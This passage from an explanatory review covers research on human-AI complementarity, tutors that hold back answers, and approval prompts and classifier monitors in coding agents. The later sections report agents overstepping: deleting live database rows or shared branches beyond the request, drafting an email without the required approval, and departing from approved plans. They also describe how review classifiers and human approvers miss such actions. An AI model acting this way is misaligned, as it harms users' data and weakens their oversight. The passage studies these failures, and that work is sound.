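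The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, while individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time and majority votes 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority votes were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. This approach, called selective automation, also worked best in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

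Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of people different parts of the AI's output. The table compares each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with that of people who had no assistance. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
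| Search results and selected quotes | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict | Better | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two complete outputs for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Selected quotes without a verdict were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, to 73.3 percent. When the AI was right, people who saw the quotes were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without assistance. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent without assistance, so the quotes did no detectable harm.

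People who saw the quotes, the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84 to 86 percent, but they lost that gain by following the AI when it was wrong. In the formula for joint performance, both the quotes and the full explanation raised *r*, but only the full explanation lowered *w*.

The last row of the table is a short debate. People saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts and chose between them. This prevented overreliance but removed the benefit of correct advice, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored both sides. Neither output included a rebuttal that could expose weaknesses in the other. People could also search the web, and the AI was unsure about all of these sentences, which may have made the two sides look equally strong. Debate is harder under these conditions than when it concerns a story and one hidden passage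 can settle the matter.

When people who saw the quotes handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, two points higher than when unassisted people handled them. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the group with quotes came later and could include people from earlier rounds. Unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent by the last round. In that round, the quotes no longer helped significantly and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate, so assistance that helps beginners can hinder people who have learned the task.

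### An average that hides two opposite effects

In October 2026, Jain and a larger team published *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a broader test that covered several kinds of AI oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors at Stanford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute.

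Some people worked alone, and others used one of two assistants. One, based on Claude Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. It shuffled the answers and hid which one the model preferred. The other, based on Gemini, split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

The majority answer of three people was correct on 62.5 percent of questions without assistance, 61.7 percent with the possible answers and 64.5 percent with the smaller questions. Neither assistant changed overall accuracy much. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with its assistant. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. People with an assistant caught far fewer of the AI's errors, but they also agreed with the AI more often when it was right,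 which offset the loss.

The formula for joint performance shows how the changes cancel. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of the questions. The accuracy of people working alone was about 76.3 percent on those questions and rose by 7.3 points with assistance:

Alone: 0.653 × 0.763 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.625

Assisted: 0.653 × 0.836 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.617

The same calculation for both assistants gives the following number of correct human answers per 100 questions:

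| | AI also right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| With possible answers from Sonnet | 54.6 | 7.1 | 61.7 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 49.3 | 13.2 | 62.5 |
| With smaller questions from Gemini | 56.5 | 8.0 | 64.5 |

If the person's answer is final, only their overall accuracy matters, and the Gemini assistant improved it slightly. But an organisation that collects human judgements to check an AI already has the AI's answers, so the judgements add useful information only when people are right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted people would be right 78.0 percent of the time. With assisted people, that figure drops to about 72.4 percent. For Gemini, it drops from 76.6 to about 71.4 percent, even though the assisted people were more accurate than the unassisted ones.

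When an AI agent's detailed plan was unsafe, people working alone recognised this 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent when they were given possible answers and 84.9 percent when they were given smaller questions. With this help, they were more accurate on safe plans, so they may have become more willing to call any plan safe. That could be dangerous in practice if approving an unsafe plan does much more harm than rejecting a safe one.

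Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time in a test of lie detection and 16 percent in a test about values. They couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The preferred answer may have come with the most convincing rationale, or people may have found the same mistake plausible. Unlike judges in a debate, they saw no arguments against the preferred answer.

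The Gemini assistant was supposed to leave people the parts where its confidence was low. In a test of cultural knowledge, though, it answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the assistants may not have caused all of the differences. They also sorted the questions using model answers that were separate from the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models that produced those answers could search the web, but the assistants could not. This probably contributed to a fall of 26.3 points on one of the two sets when people used the list of possible answers. But the loss of useful corrections appeared with both assistants, and it matches what Jain and colleagues found when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

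The researchers also tried to combine the answers after collecting them, mostly by using confidence to decide whether to trust the person or the AI. Across 260 combinations of methods and data, even the best rule for each one averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two. People and the AI made different mistakes, but their confidence did not show reliably enough who was wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest testing assistants that show evidence without a verdict, or that ask for the person's judgement before giving advice.

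## Tutors that hold back the answer

Researchers judged most of the earlier designs by the decisions people made while using the AI. A tutor is meant to teach students to solve problems on their own, so the test is how well they do later without the AI. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a tax program could complete someone's return correctly every year and leave them unable to fill in a form themselves.

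### Hints in a mathematics class

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested both measures at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

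The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version of the same model. Teachers gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

The table adds the effects in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the average score of the classes without AI.

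| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127 percent and removed the harm on the exam, but its students did no better there than classes that used the textbook without AI. They scored 0.4 points lower, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two.

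Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, it was right only 51 percent of the time, so it could also have harmed learning by teaching wrong methods. But if its mistakes were the main problem, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. Its errors in reasoning, by far the more common kind, clearly lowered practice scores but made little difference to exam scores.

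Unlike the chatbot, the tutor version had the correct solution and withheld it. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but the chatbot's errors had only a small effect, which suggests that withholding the answer explains most of the gap in results.

Students couldn't tell how much they had learned. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better.

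A tutor may need to do more than hold back answers to improve on a textbook. *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, from gentic.news, describes a randomised trial of an AI tutor that also wrote and adapted problems for each student, and it raised final test scores.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults often have to learn at work, without a teacher and with a deadline. Shen and Tamkin recreated this situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as quickly as they could. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

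The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, not a significant difference. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15.

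The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. People need the same skill to check AI-written code, so using an assistant can make them worse at supervising it. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators who no longer ran the plant by hand.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

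| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
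| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and were no slower. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code, as the fastest group did, but then asked it to explain the code. If those questions caused the difference, a tutor might not need to hold back the answer, as long as it got the learner to study the answer afterwards.

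Two people are weak evidence for that conclusion. The participants also chose how to use the AI, and a programmer who is curious about how a library works might learn more with any tool. Only an experiment that assigned people to these patterns could show which ones help.

### Asking for solutions and asking for explanations

Other experiments also suggest that the effect of AI help depends on what people ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a set of trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

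Some of the loss appears almost immediately. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT averaged 5.9 minutes on one task, while students without it averaged 11.4 minutes. But right after the session, only 48 percent of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the other group.

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain persisted a week later. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. According to the review, the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when access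 ended.

The results may differ because the AI replaced different kinds of work. In the mathematics classes, the chatbot did the same work the exam would test. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the AI could take over some of the writing and leave students more time for the topic.

The comparisons between kinds of request can mislead, however, because people who ask for solutions may already be struggling. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Part of that difference could have existed before anyone used the AI, so the researchers also modelled each person's initial ability.

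### Conversations about fake news

An AI can persuade someone that a particular story is false without teaching them to recognise other false stories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026, first posted in October 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer. Afterwards, they rated the same items again and judged new ones without the chatbot.

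The conversations raised accuracy on the items they covered by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline came from failing to spot fakes.

It is less clear that participants had lost a skill. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not significant. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the AI. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. It is therefore better evidence that the conversations taught participants nothing lasting than that they harmed participants' skills in the long term.

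The kind of help the chatbot gave may explain why. If it finds that no news outlet reported an event, that settles one headline but doesn't help the participant judge the next. For that, they would have to learn to search for themselves, and the chatbot did the searching for them.

In conversations where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly worse at detecting fakes, but they tended to be better at it afterwards. A good tutor should produce this pattern, and Danry's earlier experiment had found that questions helped people judge flawed arguments. But the later benefit could easily be due to chance, because it was only just significant (r = 0.29, p = 0.047) and the researchers had classified the conversations by 21 strategies.

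### Study modes

AI companies now offer tutors of this kind to everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that asks guiding questions, gives hints and tests the user's knowledge instead of giving answers outright. Anthropic's Claude has a similar learning mode, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* describes both as guiding students to an answer without doing the work for them. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI have worked with Estonia on "Socratic" versions of Gemini and ChatGPT for schools.

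ChatGPT's study mode launched as a set of instructions to the existing model, and OpenAI warned that it would sometimes behave inconsistently and make mistakes. Bastani and colleagues' tutor also relied on instructions, but these included a teacher's solution to every problem. Students who bring their own homework to a study mode usually have no solution to give it, so the quality of the hints is limited by how well the model can work out the problem itself.

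Users can turn study mode on and off during a conversation. At launch, parents and school administrators had no way to keep it on, according to *Openai chatgpt ai study mode answer*. A student who gets tired of hints can therefore switch to the ordinary chatbot, the version that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some could use one of two versions of study mode, and the rest used ordinary online sources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher. In neuroscience, technical problems cut into the study time of students with study mode, and their results were not distinguishable from the other group's.

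OpenAI compared everyone who was offered study mode with everyone who wasn't, however much they used it. This is the right comparison for a voluntary tool, because keen students would make it look better if the study counted only regular users. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether holding back the answer helped. Contractor and Reyes found gains from AI without a special study mode.

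OpenAI argues that exam scores miss much of how AI affects learning over time, and has developed its own measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* calls the exam results mixed and expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure for its own product. Long-term measures are still useful because a single exam can't show whether a gain lasts, but they would be more convincing if they came from evaluators independent of OpenAI.

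### When students can leave

Estonia is testing such tutors on nearly 20,000 students. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, says in ERR's *AI Leap project lead* that students see potential in the learning app, ITI, but also find it "really annoying". Some students refuse to use AI, some use it to understand their lessons, and others use whatever makes schoolwork easier.

*OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a November 2026 OpenAI report, gives ITI an average satisfaction rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people. Its net promoter score, the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics, was −27.5. These low ratings may simply mean that the app makes students work. The report contains no results on learning yet, and OpenAI warns that neither use nor satisfaction is evidence of learning, as the students in Turkey show.

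But a student who dislikes the app can stop using it. Dr. Web's *Estland verteilt Zugänge zu ChatGPT, das nicht bei Hausaufgaben hilft* points out that nothing prevents Estonian students from opening ordinary ChatGPT in the next tab, and Shah reports that some try to get around the restrictions. In Turkey, a teacher and another staff member were in the room to make sure students used only the assigned program. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the paid adults who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next one, after stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did.

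Students can therefore choose whether to accept the friction of a study mode, unlike the doctors who could not order an antibiotic until they responded to the prompt. A study mode reaches students who already want to learn, but can do little for those who only want to finish the assignment.

### Desirable difficulties

The case for keeping this friction comes from research on memory. According to Arkeus' *Desirable Difficulties*, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that make practice harder but improve long-term learning. *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee?* (2026) gives as examples spreading practice out over time, mixing different kinds of problems, and producing an answer instead of reading one. All three tend to cause more mistakes during practice, so a teacher who looks only at practice scores would remove them. An AI that gives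 the answer immediately removes the need for students to produce it themselves.

The University of Toronto psychologists Emily Zohar, Paul Bloom and Michael Inzlicht extend the idea beyond schools in *Against Frictionless AI* (2026). They argue that AI puts the outcome before the process, which takes away struggles that teach people and labour that gives their lives meaning. According to Developments Today's *The Friction We Need*, they want to preserve productive friction but don't object to convenience in general. They propose that AI act as a copilot instead of an autopilot by asking users to make decisions at key stages or offering alternatives that users have to assess, according to Bug.hr's *'Savršeni' AI nije dobar jer slabi sposobnost kritičkog razmišljanja*.

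The Learning Scientists' *Unwanted Ease* notes that a task that is too hard can hinder learning. A beginner who can't understand a hint gains nothing from waiting for the solution. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises a different objection from Alex Reid. He thinks teachers who try to engineer friction into a course reduce learning to predictable outcomes, which AI can easily produce.

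Many people also want the result and have no use for the skill. Someone who files one tax return a year may be happy never to learn the rules for home offices. Suppose a tool raises a person's score by *G* when it is available and lowers it by *L* when it isn't, and the person does a share *u* of their later work without it. The tool improves their average score if:

(1 − u)·G > u·L, or u < G/(G + L)

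The ordinary chatbot in Turkey had a *G* of 13.7 points and an *L* of 5.4, so the limit is about 72 percent. By this calculation, even a student who worked alone two thirds of the time would do better with the chatbot than with the textbook. The student would do better still with the tutor version, because it had a larger *G* and almost no *L*.

The calculation overstates the case for the chatbot by assuming that people who have learned less can still use the AI equally well, but people with weaker skills are worse at catching its mistakes. Heiss (2026), in *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee?*, describes this problem from a teacher's perspective. He reluctantly uses language models in his own work, where he has the expertise they require, and worries about how students will acquire that expertise if a model can complete their assignments in seconds. A taxpayer can reasonably skip the work of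 learning if someone else can check the return, but a trainee accountant has to learn to do that checking.

Trainees may accept the difficulty more readily if they know they will have to work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI. A style of practice that the researchers link to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major competitions that test programmers without AI. The researchers think that qualifying for these competitions selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The data can't show whether expecting to be tested without AI also changes how people practise, but a school could find out by announcing an exam without AI to some classes at the start of term and to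 others only at the end.

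## Approval prompts in coding agents

Many programmers have turned off the approval prompts in coding agents because they found them annoying, just as students can leave a study mode. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and command. A developer who wanted a bug fixed might have to approve an edit, then a command to run the tests, then a second edit, and could not start a long task and walk away.

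People could approve an action with a click, without giving a reason, but the prompts still tired them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who thought the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The result is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after having to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

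Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how users avoided approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that the agent could run practically anything. At some point, 62 percent of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without automated review, many users would therefore probably have had no review at all.

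### A second model as the reviewer

In auto mode, another AI model does the reviewing. The mode launched in March 2026, only on Team plans and only with an administrator's approval (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This change extends auto mode to many people who don't program.

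Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only some of an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can undo edits with version control. A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks most other actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns back to the user. This is a form of selective automation, except that the classifier handles most of the doubtful cases instead of the user.

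Before the classifier judges an action, Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might claim that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. When the engineers included the explanations and other removed material in a test, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

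The classifier's own reasoning also had a mixed effect. A quick yes-or-no filter checks each action, and a slower second stage reasons only about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's request. The filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reasoning identified the danger but concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

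Seventeen percent of 52 actions is only about nine, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully checks every action.

### The planted command

Few people seem to check that carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it gave when it first described auto mode. Like a high override rate for medical alerts, that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the actions may have been harmless. To find out how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

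The testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

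Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People stopped 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Part of this decline may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue can't be the main problem in this study, because people approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have arrived with a habit of clicking, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

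The last possibility is a serious limitation because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 percent of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is often reasonable. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its study doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

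However, the gap is probably too large for these objections to reverse. If people stopped dangerous commands three times as often on their own projects, they would stop about 41 percent, still less than half the classifier's rate. The earlier test on employees' sessions also suggests that the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions. If an agent proposed 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, people who spent five seconds on each prompt would need about 14 hours and, at the testers' rate, would stop one or two of the ten. The classifier would stop about nine and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, and most of those blocks would require the agent to make another attempt.

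The study tested one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show that people are unable to review commands. A prompt that explained the command's effects might have worked better.

### Evidence from real projects

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

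Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it could show a difference between equally safe modes. Suppose both modes produce ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the safety systems flag 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode ones. The rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions, so this remains possible. Some manual users may also have had broad rules that let commands run without review. Auto mode sets such rules aside, which could make it safer even if the classifier were no better than an attentive person.

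The productivity figure has the same weakness. Among teams and companies that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Developers who already produce a lot may be the most eager to get rid of prompts, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

Independent researchers have mainly asked developers about their habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered the questions about permissions and could choose several answers. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. About three quarters said they checked more closely when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they notice which requests those are.

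In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no significant link between reviewing agents' code carefully and reviewing their actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. Reviewing the code later is no substitute for reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

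Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Seventy percent of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining requests less closely. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so they can't confirm the 13.6 percent, but they suggest that the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the testers' result.

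Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems, and another who returns to manual approval before Claude comments on a colleague's code. A manager at a third company doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so their examples are weak evidence of how many users make such exceptions.

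### Why people question plans but not commands

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

The difference partly reflects frequency and stakes. A task may have one plan but dozens of commands, and a poor plan can waste the whole session. Vasconcelos and colleagues theorize that people check advice when the expected benefit exceeds the effort. If one command in 1,000 would destroy two hours of work, checking saves at most 7.2 seconds per command on average, so a developer who needs longer than that to understand each command loses time overall. If 39 percent of plans need changes and carrying out an uncorrected one wastes 20 minutes, reading a plan saves almost eight minutes on average.

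This makes approving commands quickly look reasonable, but only as long as two hours of work is the worst that can happen. If one of those commands could erase a company's customer records, checking has a far larger benefit, and most of it goes to people other than the developer who checks.

Users are also better able to judge a plan than a command, because a plan is in ordinary language and they know what they asked for. They may not understand a command, or may understand it and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt lacked information the user needed. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and some reports involved both problems. A survey of approval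 designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), notes that plans and before-and-after views of a file give users the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line.

People often reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39 percent does not measure how often they catch danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task, 54 percent said its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34 percent cited a risky command. Plans make the first two problems easy to see but may hide a risky command. A plan to "clean up old branches" sounds harmless, but in one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent with a similar instruction deleted copies on the shared server.

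Plan approval also relies on the agent following the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers revise plans with their agents to steer the agents away from expected mistakes. But experienced developers also tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, so they can easily miss later departures from it. Asking reviewers to examine a plan's assumptions, as the January 2026 experiment did, doesn't address this problem, because the agent departs from the plan after the review is over.

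### Prompts in plain language

If people approve dangerous commands partly because they can't read them, clearer prompts should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied prompts that describe each action in everyday words. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

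One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and left the person to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
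| Person, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Model first, then person | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules, then person | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

Participants in this experiment blocked actions far more often than the testers in Anthropic's study did. The plain wording of the prompts is one plausible reason, but the experiment had no group with technical prompts for comparison. Participants also had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions overstepped the task, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21 percent let it announce their trip publicly.

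Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people stricter, although 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause fatigue. The model left every action that overstepped for people to judge, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would judge these actions better, as auto mode's classifier has to.

Letting people write their own rules seemed to protect them less well. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing rules in advance didn't make them more careful when a particular case arose. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

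### Other companies' designs

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026, before auto mode became a default. Their designs varied even within one company:

| Product | How it handled approval |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Asked the user by default. Users could switch on review by a model, but only for all tools at once |
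| ChatGPT in chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | Offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled |
| Claude chatbot | Asked by default, but a model sometimes approved actions without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Asked for access to a folder, which the user could not later withdraw within that session |

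In one test of the Claude chatbot, the researchers set an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The only stricter setting blocked the tool. Michael and Roesner conclude that companies often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can't inspect or control. Codex did make the choice visible, with a switch that was off by default. Devin, another coding agent, avoids some prompts by asking users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

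### Helping the overseer

Anthropic responds to inattentive reviewers by asking for their approval less often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think companies should make people better able to review. They agree that approval fatigue is real, but blame the way companies design and deploy agents. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to supervise it while doing their own work. Like Bainbridge, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly supervise lose the skills they need for it. They add that users' approvals may shape the agent.

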